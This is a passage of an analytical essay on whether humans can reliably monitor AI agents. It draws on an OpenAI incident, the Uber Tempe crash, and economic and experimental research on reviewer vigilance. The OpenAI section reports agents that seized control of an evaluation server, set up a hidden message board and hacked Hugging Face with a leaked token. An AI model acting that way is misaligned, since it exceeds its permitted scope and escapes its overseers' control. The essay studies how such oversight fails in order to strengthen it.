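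We should also be careful about judging the on-call staff by one decision. That serious miss shows that their process could fail, but we can't estimate their miss rate because OpenAI has not published how many alerts they handled that summer, or how often they were right to let a run continue.

Outsiders have examined the agents' conduct more closely than the staff's decisions. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they covered June 26 to July 13. Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only. Both periods exclude the late-May observation,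 and the investigation was about the agents' conduct. What the public knows about the staff's decisions therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped them.

### What would a check at OpenAI have had to examine?

Any answer to this is an inference, because nobody can rerun the summer with a better check in place, but the dates narrow the possible answers.

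The on-call staff of June 27 might well have passed a test that checked only whether they opened alerts promptly and found the cause. To catch their mistake, a second reviewer would have had to examine the same evidence, without seeing the first verdict, and ask whether the evaluation allowed agents to use the server in this way. A review within a week would have come by July 4, before the agents' activity took the server down, but a monthly review could easily have come after the break-in. A random sample of closed alerts could also have missed this one, so the review would have needed to cover every case in which staff confirmed forbidden behaviour and let the run continue.

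Stopping that one run might not have been enough. The company interrupted the agents on July 5, then resumed evaluations on July 7 without understanding what they were doing. The decision to resume therefore needed a check as much as the decision not to stop. Before evaluations resumed, someone outside the response team could have asked whether anybody had explained why the agents were seeking control of the server, and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. A search for earlier cases should have turned up the June 27 alert, and perhaps the late-May observation.

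The late-May observation allowed the most time for a check, about six weeks. Nobody has suggested that the team misjudged what it saw, so the check would instead have needed to test whether a team that notices forbidden behaviour knows whom to tell, and whether the report reaches someone with the power to stop a run. A company can test this by picking a few recent observations and tracing each one to the person who made a decision about it. If an observation went no further than a team's own notes, the company has found a fault in its reporting before it matters.

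A check on June 27 or July 7 would have changed the outcome only if it had led a leader to respond strongly enough. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 ran on a model trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. Repairing the server could not remove what the model had learned, so OpenAI probably needed to hold the model back or isolate it much more strictly. It stopped all training and use of the model on July 25.

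### Would wider automated monitoring have been enough?

OpenAI is relying heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated review of agents' written reasoning and actions. Before agents breached Hugging Face, it already used this monitoring on its internal coding agents but gave less attention to research workloads such as ExploitGym. OpenAI claims its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach.

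This is plausible because the agents were often frank in their reasoning. One wrote that they were attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "potentially outside intended scope". A monitor that reads such a sentence has far better evidence than one that sees only network traffic.

But the claim is a reconstruction, made after OpenAI studied this incident in detail. The company says it used hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is a poor guide to how it would do on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. In an evaluation that asks agents to attack software, a monitor that flagged every run would also have paged the team in time, but it would have sent many unnecessary pages too.

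The larger difficulty is that the person who is paged may not act in time. The June 27 alert reached OpenAI's staff two weeks before the break-in, and they decided to let the run continue. Even if the new monitor paged someone every time, the result would still depend on that person's response, and OpenAI has published no estimate of how often people would act soon enough.

Better evidence might also improve people's decisions, since someone who reads an agent's own doubts about whether an attack is allowed would find it harder to dismiss the case as normal testing. But OpenAI's claim covers only the timing of the page. The company's new rule that staff must dismiss a flag or pause the agent within 30 minutes should help when a responder is undecided. The staff on June 27 seem to have made up their minds, as they had found an explanation and concluded that the run could go on. A responder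 who makes the same mistake under the new rule could dismiss the flag as a false positive well within the 30 minutes.

### The Tempe crash

The record of the Uber crash is much more complete, partly because a camera inside the car filmed the operator whose job was to watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An operator supervising a moving car has seconds to act, so the case bears more directly on people who watch an agent live than on those who read transcripts days later. Uber's handling of its operators is relevant to both groups.

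On the evening of March 18, 2018, the car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road away from any crosswalk. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in such situations, to avoid reacting violently to false alarms and to let the operator take over. The system did not warn the operator when that second began. The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and she started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

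The operator had placed her phone low in the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NTSB investigators used video of her to measure where she looked. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console. In about the last three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 and a half minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

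According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. The board named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against their complacency about automation. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

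The NTSB describes the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. That may be right, but it doesn't look like the gradual lapse of attention that laboratory studies find within a single watch, because she began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road. If her attention had declined, it had probably done so over the preceding months, when she completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The board has no measurements from earlier trips, so we can't tell whether the distraction was a habit or, if it was, when it began.

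### What Uber could have seen

Uber could have found out, because its test cars carried cameras that faced the operator and stored the video. The company told investigators that managers made random spot-checks of this video, but it could not document how often. It conceded that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a video of this operator. Meanwhile, Uber's staff regularly reviewed footage from the cars' outward-facing cameras to improve the driving system.

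Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Most checks followed a report, so the number is a poor guide to how many others were using phones unnoticed. The operator in the crash had no reprimands, and no colleagues had reported her. Uber had even rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these criteria required anyone to check whether she watched the road. Because nobody had checked, her clean record was very weak evidence that she was paying attention, just as a reviewer's finding no problems is weak evidence of careful review.

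Uber had also just removed an informal check. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave both tasks to a single operator, so it could put more cars on the road. According to Fortune (2019), this happened less than five months before the crash, and other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. The NTSB points out that the second person could also spot a hazard and, simply by being there, remind the driver of the job. Few drivers would stream a television show with a colleague in the car. Removing the second operator made it more important to review the video, but Uber did not start reviewing more of it.

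A check could have changed the outcome only if it examined where the operator was looking. Searching the video for phones would not have been enough, because she kept hers outside the camera's view. The check could have worked at two speeds, and what follows about both is again inference.

The driver's longest look away from the road came about 23 minutes before the crash, so a check during the trip would have had about that long to prevent it. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who examines the video. This system would presumably have sounded many times on the night of the crash. The chime alone might have been enough. If it wasn't, a supervisor could have ordered her off the road, but only by reading the first reports immediately rather than the next morning.

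A slower check of recorded video could have worked only if the operator had behaved similarly on earlier shifts. In that case, there would have been almost five months to notice the behavior before the crash, because she switched to training as a sole operator on October 25, 2017. The external reviewers Uber hired after the crash recommended periodic, unannounced checks of this general kind.

Checking the operators would have taken modest effort. Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators for each supervisor. If each supervisor had watched one randomly chosen ten-minute clip of each of their operators every week, the work would have taken about two hours and forty minutes a week. Over the 20 weeks before the crash, supervisors would have watched 20 clips of this operator. If she watched television on only one shift in ten, the chance that at least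 one clip came from such a shift would have been 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. On her last shift she looked down for a third of the time, and ten minutes of footage from a shift like that would have been plenty for a supervisor to notice.

This estimate assumes that the supervisors would have recognised the problem whenever a clip showed it. But most clips would probably have shown an operator doing the job properly, and the supervisors would have had to keep watching carefully week after week.

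## If monitors need monitors, where does the chain end?

A supervisor who reviews video of operators is also a monitor, and can stop paying attention for the same reasons they do. If the company appoints someone to check the supervisors, that person will need checking too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). His title comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard wives because nobody could trust the guards. Since the supply of guards is finite, the regress seems to make enforcement impossible.

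Extra levels of monitors need not add much work. Suppose each level checks one in fifty of the cases that the level below has handled. For every 2,500 transcripts that reviewers read, the second level checks 50 and the third checks one. Even an endless chain would add only 1/50 + 1/50² + 1/50³ + … = 1/49, or about 2 per cent, to the reviewers' work. The bigger problem is giving the person at the third level a reason to check that one case carefully when nobody will look at their work.

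Hurwicz thought Juvenal too pessimistic, because in practice people follow many rules fairly well. A rule holds when breaking it is less attractive than obeying it, which doesn't always require a guard. A car park, for example, can install a device that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. The equivalent for AI agents might be software that pauses an agent whenever nobody answers an alert in time, although someone has to keep that software switched on. The chain can also end with what Hurwicz calls an "intervenor", a person whose own ethics rule out corruption and who has enough power or respect to discourage it in others.

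Self-interest can also end the chain of monitors. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates, which gives even selfish officials a reason to supervise them. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation. The sting advanced those officials' careers, so they acted without anyone having to monitor them.

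### Paying monitors to find what the employer has hidden

Hurwicz's examples are mostly about corruption. A reviewer of agent transcripts is more likely to neglect the work than to take bribes, and only the reviewer knows how carefully they read. Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) deals with this hidden neglect.

Rahman's 2010 draft opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with each night's bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count the cash. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, he can make that report without counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the cash to know which report will earn his wage. Ann doesn't need a second person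 to check his count, because she already knows whether she took money.

Employers had used this idea long before anyone modelled it. Rahman mentions airport inspectors whose screens sometimes show superimposed images of bombs, and police investigators who dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether they would hand in all the money.

Under this deal, if a waiter steals money on a night when Ann hasn't taken any, Bob will lose his wage for honestly reporting a mismatch. He can't tell the two kinds of theft apart, so he still does best to report mismatches as long as Ann's thefts are common enough compared with real ones. But Ann should investigate before she withholds his pay. Similarly, a company that plants violations among real alerts should investigate an unexpected flag before treating it as a mistake.

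Rahman also gives a reason the regress can stop. Suppose Bob finds a shortcut. If it would sometimes lead him to a different report than a full count would, Ann can arrange a theft that exposes the shortcut and make it unprofitable. If it always leads to the same report as a full count, it catches thefts just as well, so Ann has no need to prevent it. Skipping the identical boilerplate at the top of every transcript, for example, is a harmless shortcut for a reviewer. The argument holds only if Ann can arrange every kind of theft that a shortcut might miss. That is hard with AI agents, because a company can plant only the kinds of misconduct that someone there has thought of.

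### How much does a catch have to be worth?

A simple model shows why arranged violations help. Let c be the cost to a reviewer of looking carefully at one case, e the probability that the case contains a real problem, and w the reward for each catch. Assume for now that a careful look always finds the problem and a careless one never does. Looking carefully then earns e × w on average, so it pays only when

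e × w ≥ c, or equivalently w ≥ c / e.

If the employer also arranges violations at rate a, the condition becomes approximately w ≥ c / (e + a). With a cost of $2 per case, the smallest sufficient rewards are as follows.

| Real problems | Arranged violations | Smallest reward per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | $200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | $20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | About $100 |

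The average reward per case is $2 in every row, so the employer's expected cost is the same, but the time a reviewer waits for a reward differs. Someone who reads 50 transcripts a week would earn the $20,000 about once every four years, which is too rare to affect how they read day to day. With arranged violations, they could earn about $100 a week.

Paying for correct verdicts instead of catches costs the employer far more. When one case in 10,000 contains a problem, a reviewer who clears everything unread is still right 9,999 times out of 10,000. Careful reading therefore raises their expected pay per case by only one ten-thousandth of the payment for a correct verdict. To raise it by $2, the employer must pay $20,000 per correct verdict, which it would owe on practically every case. A queue of 1,000 cases would cost about $20 million, compared with an average of $2,000 if the employer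 paid only for catches.

The Wharton School's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, written with the help of generative AI, summarizes research by two of the school's professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to the summary, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, a problem the professors call the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational manager might then prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures.

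Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no way of paying for accuracy stops the payment needed to sustain a worker's effort from growing as the AI improves. If pay is proportional to the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Other formulas, such as a bonus for a high overall score, might do better, but the payment must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p for a worker who doesn't mind risk. When errors fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the lower bound rises a hundredfold for proportional pay and doubles for other formulas. The proof also covers random spot checks of ordinary cases, which a worker who never looked would nearly always pass because the AI is nearly always right.

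Their solution resembles Ann's. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of cases and pays the worker a bonus for correcting it. In their simplest example, the worker's effort equals the share of planted errors multiplied by the bonus, however rarely the AI makes errors of its own. An employer who plants twice as many errors can therefore halve the bonus and get the same effort. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, but they assumed that workers respond as the formula predicts, so the experiments don't show that real people do.

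Another weakness of a bonus for catches alone is that a reviewer could collect every bonus by flagging every case unread. Rahman's scheme prevents this by also paying for correct clearances. If careful reading costs the reviewer $2 per case and one case in 50 is an arranged violation, his formulas give $100 for flagging an arranged violation and about $2.04 for clearing a clean case. Flagging everything or clearing everything then earns an average of $2 per case. Careful reading earns an average of $4, or $2 after the cost of reading, so the reviewer does equally well with all three approaches. Slightly larger payments make careful reading the best choice.

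### Where the model fails

Real reviewers miss some problems even when they read carefully, and catch some when they skim. Suppose a careful reader catches 80 per cent of planted violations and a skimmer catches 40 per cent. Careful reading then adds only 40 percentage points, so the bonus must rise from about $100 to $250. If skimming caught planted violations just as often, no bonus would make careful reading worthwhile. Even frequent tests therefore give reviewers hardly any reason to read carefully if the violations are easy to catch by skimming.

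The model also treats all reviewers as identical. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that arbitrarily small differences in people's ability to verify AI output can lead to sharply different behaviour. The same thing happens in the simple model if skimming catches nothing and the bonus is $130. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of problems gains about $2.09 per case from reading carefully, which just covers the $2 cost, so they read. A reviewer who catches 75 per cent gains about $1.96, so they stop reading. A team's average catch rate could therefore look acceptable even though one member had stopped reading.

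Salaried reviewers may also read carefully because they take pride in the work or fear the consequences of missing an attack. If that motivation is worth $1.50 to them, the bonus only has to cover the remaining 50 cents. That still requires $5,000 per catch when problems appear once in 10,000 cases, but only about $25 with arranged violations. If the motivation is worth $2 or more, no bonus is necessary. Wharton's summary advises managers that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This may be true, but the summary includes no measurements of professionals at work. A more cautious conclusion is that a company shouldn't assume its reviewers' motivation is strong enough, or that it will last through years without a catch.

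A deeper problem is that the model treats inattention as a choice. Reviewers miss some problems because their attention wanders, or because they have come to need stronger evidence before flagging a problem, without realising it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also follow AI advice too often, even when their own judgement would produce a better result. Arranging a violation in one case in 50 may fix the incentive without preventing these misses, because problems would still be rare enough for people to overlook many of them.

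### When monitors protect each other

Arranged violations work only as long as they stay secret. In Rahman's main example, the employer secretly asks a worker to shirk and pays the monitor for noticing. Rahman acknowledges that if the worker tells the monitor about the request, both can avoid effort. In an AI company, this could happen without a bribe, since an engineer who planted a violation might warn a friend on the review team.

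*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain of monitors in which neighbours can trade bribes for silence. A monitor will expose the person below only if the reward exceeds the bribe that person would pay, which can be as large as the punishment for being exposed. But a large reward tempts monitors to invent accusations, so the punishment for a false accusation has to be larger still. The next monitor up then needs a reward larger than that punishment. Because investigations sometimes fail to uncover a lie, rewards have to keep growing along the chain. If there is any fixed limit on rewards, honest monitoring breaks down at every level. Each level may therefore cost more to keep honest than the one below, even though it has far less work.

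Hurwicz suggested closing the chain into a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Strulovici objects that each guard would then have indirect power over their own monitor, which would make collusion easier.

Strulovici assumes that monitors have no ethical motives, and concludes that institutions depend on people who have some. That is close to Hurwicz's view of intervenors, and it seems right for AI companies too. Reviewers there probably don't take money to stay quiet, but colleagues who check each other's work may go easy on each other, which has a similar effect. Good incentives can reduce how much a company relies on conscience. It makes sense for the people with the fewest ties to the reviewers to do the checks that nobody else will check.

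### Who should do the checking?

A checker must be independent of the monitors, have access to their cases and be competent enough to judge those cases. The checker should also be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the monitors. If two people each miss a quarter of all problems and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only one problem in sixteen. But the second person doesn't help catch a kind of attack that both overlook. The ratings below are inferences, not measurements.

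| Checker | Independence | Access | Competence | Chance of sharing blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | Low | High | High | High |
| Separate internal team | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| AI system | Depends on who configures it | High | Uneven | High if it resembles the automated monitor |
| Board | Medium | Low | Low for single cases | Low, but it relies on others' reports |
| Outside evaluators | High if they set their own scope | Often limited | High on AI, lower on the company's systems | Low |

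Peers already understand the transcripts and can start right away, so they are useful for correcting honest mistakes. They are poor judges of whether the whole team's standards have drifted, because they had the same training and have seen the same many harmless cases. They also have to keep working with the people they criticise. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models how a threat of retaliation can silence someone who knows of misconduct. The more an employer's interventions depend on that person's reports, the more easily the accused can tell who spoke up and punish them. A company that relies on peers should therefore also investigate some cases nobody has complained about, so that an investigation doesn't reveal that someone complained.

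A separate internal team is better placed to plant violations, because it has access to the live queue and can keep the tests secret from the reviewers. Its independence depends on who controls it. In Rahman's model, the person who arranges violations can't be the monitor, who would know the answers, or a worker who would save money whenever the monitor got one wrong. A similar conflict arises if the head of monitoring runs the tests and is judged by the results, since easy tests would make the department look good. The testing team should report to someone who isn't judged by the reviewers' scores.

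An AI system could reread every case that people have cleared, which no human team would have time to do, and it wouldn't go easy on reviewers to avoid being unpopular. But if it is built on the same model as the automated monitor or the AI-written summaries, it may well overlook the same things. It may also put in less effort than the company expects. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that AI agents can be modelled as if they weighed payment against the cost of the work, because their providers are companies that do. Its preliminary evidence is that some models adjust how long they think, and that an effort setting defaults to the middle. This doesn't show that a model holds back effort, and a customer can choose a higher setting. But a checker that thinks only briefly about cases that look routine could make the same mistake as a tired reviewer. A company can, however, quickly test an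 AI checker on thousands of cases with known answers, so its catch rate is easier to measure than a person's.

The board of directors can demand test results, dismiss managers who ignore them and order the company to stop using an agent, which makes it the nearest thing in a company to Hurwicz's voters. However, it can't usefully read transcripts, and it knows only what others report to it. Even the leaders who ran OpenAI's response on July 5 didn't hear about the agents' message board. Directors are further from the evidence than those leaders, so the board needs a way to hear directly from the testing team.

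Outside evaluators have the least reason to protect the reviewers and the best chance of noticing a habit that everyone inside takes for granted. However, the company usually decides what they can see. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, left the on-call staff's decisions largely unexamined. But Apollo Research's tests of automated reviewers suggest that outsiders can get the access they would need to test human reviewers.

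Given these strengths, it is reasonable for the internal team to run the regular tests and for outsiders to occasionally plant violations of their own, without warning the team, to check its results. Both should report to the board. Peers and AI systems can add more checks, but their agreement with the reviewers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Should institutions carry the burden instead?

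All of these arrangements assume that the company will use the agent and that somebody will watch it. Ben Green (2021) challenges that assumption for government algorithms. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. The policies still make the algorithms look safe, let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm, and shift the blame to frontline staff. Green has since made a similar point about the people who oversee Google's automated Gmail protection, noting that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

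Green would require an agency to complete two stages before it uses an algorithm. First, the agency must justify why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and give empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight works. Second, the public must review and approve that justification through a democratic process.

Uber removed the second operator from its test cars without having to show that one person could do both jobs. Under a rule like Green's, it would have needed that evidence before making the change. Under the same rule, if an AI developer's reviewers caught only 40 per cent of planted violations, the developer would have to restrict its agents until oversight improved, rather than just reprimand the reviewers.

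The proposal is harder to apply to a private developer than to a public agency, because no electorate approves the developer's internal use of agents, and a board that answers to shareholders is a weak substitute. Any approval would also need to expire unless new tests supported it, because a team that did well in tests before launch may do much worse after a year of harmless alerts. The institution would still need good individual monitors to read the transcripts, even if it took responsibility for their failures.

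Green's approach helps at the top of the chain, where nobody is left to check the last checker. In an ordinary company, an agent keeps running if people neglect the final check, but it would stop if permission to use it lapsed without fresh evidence that oversight works. Managers would then have their own reason to make sure the tests happen, but also a reason to accept weak ones. The decision to renew permission should therefore belong to people who don't gain from keeping the agent running.

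## Can you tell from a monitor's behaviour that they have stopped looking?

When a rule ties permission to fresh evidence, the easiest evidence to collect is the record that monitors leave as they work. Review software can record how long a case stays open, how often a monitor approves or overrides an agent's action, and how often they ask for more information before deciding. A company can also ask monitors how confident they are, or give them devices that track their eyes and heart rate. These are passive signals, which a company can collect without changing what comes through the monitor's queue.

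Each signal has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Signal | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Short review time | The monitor did not read the case | The case was simple, or the monitor knows where to look |
| Many approvals, few overrides | The monitor approves by habit | The agent causes few problems |
| Few requests for more evidence | The monitor takes the agent's account on trust | The log already holds what they need |
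| High stated confidence | The monitor doesn't know what they missed | The monitor checked well |
| Wandering eyes, calm heartbeat | The monitor's mind is elsewhere | The monitor is thinking, or has settled into the job |

Passive signals are better at showing that someone didn't look than that they did. In the Tempe crash, the video of the operator's eyes was strong evidence because nobody can watch the road while looking down at a phone. A reviewer who closes a 7,230-word log after one minute can't have read it all, since that would take about 29 minutes at 250 words a minute. But a reviewer who keeps the log open for half an hour may have spent the time answering email, or may have looked into the case and still judged it wrongly, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27.

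### What thirty-six programmers missed

To learn which signals go with good oversight, researchers need cases where they know what the person should have found. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me*, after interviewing 12 regular users of AI tools. One interviewee described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked, with no interest in how the agent reached the result. Another noticed how little they had been checking only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

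In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks. An agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing it in. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect, which made automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

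In one task, for example, the agent wrote code to calculate what each member of a gym-like business owed, but the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not have exposed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance wouldn't have been zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom used them.

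Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying the defects they missed. In 34 of the 43 cases (79 per cent) where the defect remained, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 for unresolved defects and 4.30 for resolved ones. Participants then saw how their first three solutions had done, but their confidence on silent-defect tasks was practically the same in the second round. A company that rechecked only low-confidence verdicts would have missed about four in five of these failures.

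Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. They averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. However, people who generally rated themselves high didn't spend more time or run more tests than people who rated themselves low. A company could therefore learn something when a monitor's rating falls below that person's usual level, but not by comparing ratings between monitors.

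Time spent on the task was the clearest signal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Anyone who found a defect then had to correct the code and test it again, so the gap may overstate how much longer they spent looking.

A fixed time limit would also have misjudged whole tasks, because review time means little without some allowance for how hard the case is. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the refund task and resolved 75 per cent of its defects. A task about overlapping class times took longer, at 8.7 minutes, but only one participant in twelve found that its code wrongly merged two classes when one began as the other ended.

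Participants also spent more of their time without typing on defects they resolved (62 per cent) than on those they did not (43 per cent), while typing speed and cursor movement did not differ. They were probably reading and thinking during those pauses, so software that counts time without typing as idleness would penalise them for it.

### Busy monitors who checked the wrong thing

Most participants did more than the minimum. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got.

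| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by another route | 2 |

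In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant did some extra checking. Often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work, but a count of their questions and tests would have made them look diligent.

In the second round, participants resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36, yet the share who did extra checks stayed at about 91 per cent. They had become better at choosing what to test and at understanding the result. Practice, or having just learned that some of their solutions had failed, could explain the improvement. A company that counted checks would not have noticed it.

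What a reviewer asks for is therefore a better sign of attention than how often they ask for more evidence. A reviewer who asks what happens to refunds has thought of a particular way the agent could fail, but a reviewer can write "please check this" without thinking about the case. Sorting requests this way takes judgement. When two of the researchers independently classified a sample of participants' messages and tests, they agreed on 75 per cent of them.

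### Eyes, pulse and the effect of a visible failure

Participants wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze and a watch that measured their pulse and breathing. Across all silent-defect tasks, their eyes settled on 147 points per minute when they resolved the defect and 167 when they didn't. But among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other, the rate was about seven points per minute higher on the task they resolved. The overall gap may therefore reflect differences between people rather than between careful and careless work.

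The pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use. None of the measurements from the watch reliably separated resolved defects from missed ones, and they mainly showed that participants became calmer as the session went on. Averages over a whole task could hide brief lapses, so better sensors and finer analysis might still find a difference. For now, a company has no good reason to judge a monitor's attention by heart rate.

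Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at silent defects that came after a blatant one. Participants resolved 12 of 24 when the silent defect was in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that a single success can undo the effect.

The evidence for this is thin. The 11 cases came from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. Participants who met the silent defect before the blatant one in a round did about as well (39 per cent) as those who met it afterwards (40 per cent). The counts also don't quite match the 40 per cent figure, because 12 and 1 add up to 13 of 35, while 40 per cent of 35 is 14. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its result would double to 2 of 11.

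All these participants were users of an agent in a laboratory, not professional monitors, and one remarked that the tasks felt low-stakes. A trained reviewer might catch far more, or might catch less because they lack context, so the 39 per cent figure isn't a reliable estimate for reviewers in an AI company. It is more plausible that confidence and visible activity would be poor guides there too, because a person who hasn't thought of a risk has no reason to doubt their verdict, but nobody has yet shown this for professional reviewers.

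### What does a high approval rate mean?

Approval rates are the easiest signal to collect, since the software already stores each decision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93 per cent. The two figures may not be comparable, because by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, which changes the mix of prompts users still see.

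Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex, but notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that people don't approve everything, but they can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design, so the contrast is weak evidence about how alert they are to danger.

A high rate alone proves nothing. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect monitor would approve 99.9 per cent of them. A rising rate is equally hard to read, because it depends on the agent as well as the monitor. With base rate b, catch rate H and false alarm rate F,

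approval rate = 1 − [b × H + (1 − b) × F].

A fall in any of these three quantities can raise the approval rate. In the invented example below, a monitor reviews 1,000 actions and at first approves 87.5 per cent of them. Three different changes each raise that rate to 92 per cent.

| | Real problems | Problems caught | False alarms | Approval rate | Problems approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 45 | 87.5% | 20 |
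| The agent improves | 40 | 32 | 48 | 92% | 8 |
| The monitor stops raising false alarms | 100 | 80 | 0 | 92% | 20 |
| The monitor looks less carefully | 100 | 55 | 25 | 92% | 45 |

The number of problems that get through ranges from 8 to 45, and a manager can't tell these cases apart from the approval rate. A manager who guessed wrong would either reprimand a monitor whose agent had improved or leave a failing monitor alone.

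You can tell an attentive monitor from one who has stopped looking only if you know which actions were dangerous. Anthropic ensured this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers by replacing the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

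Anthropic published these results to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some of the drop over the session may also reflect who got that far, since the testers who clicked fastest saw the most prompts. These are reasons to doubt the exact numbers, but the distortion would have to be very large for the true catch rate to be good when the measured one was 13.6 per cent. The low catch rate supports the suspicion that testers had stopped looking, which the approval rate alone could not do.

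### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

The most detailed record of changing approval rates comes from open-source software, where people review pull requests in public. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests during about seven months of 2025.

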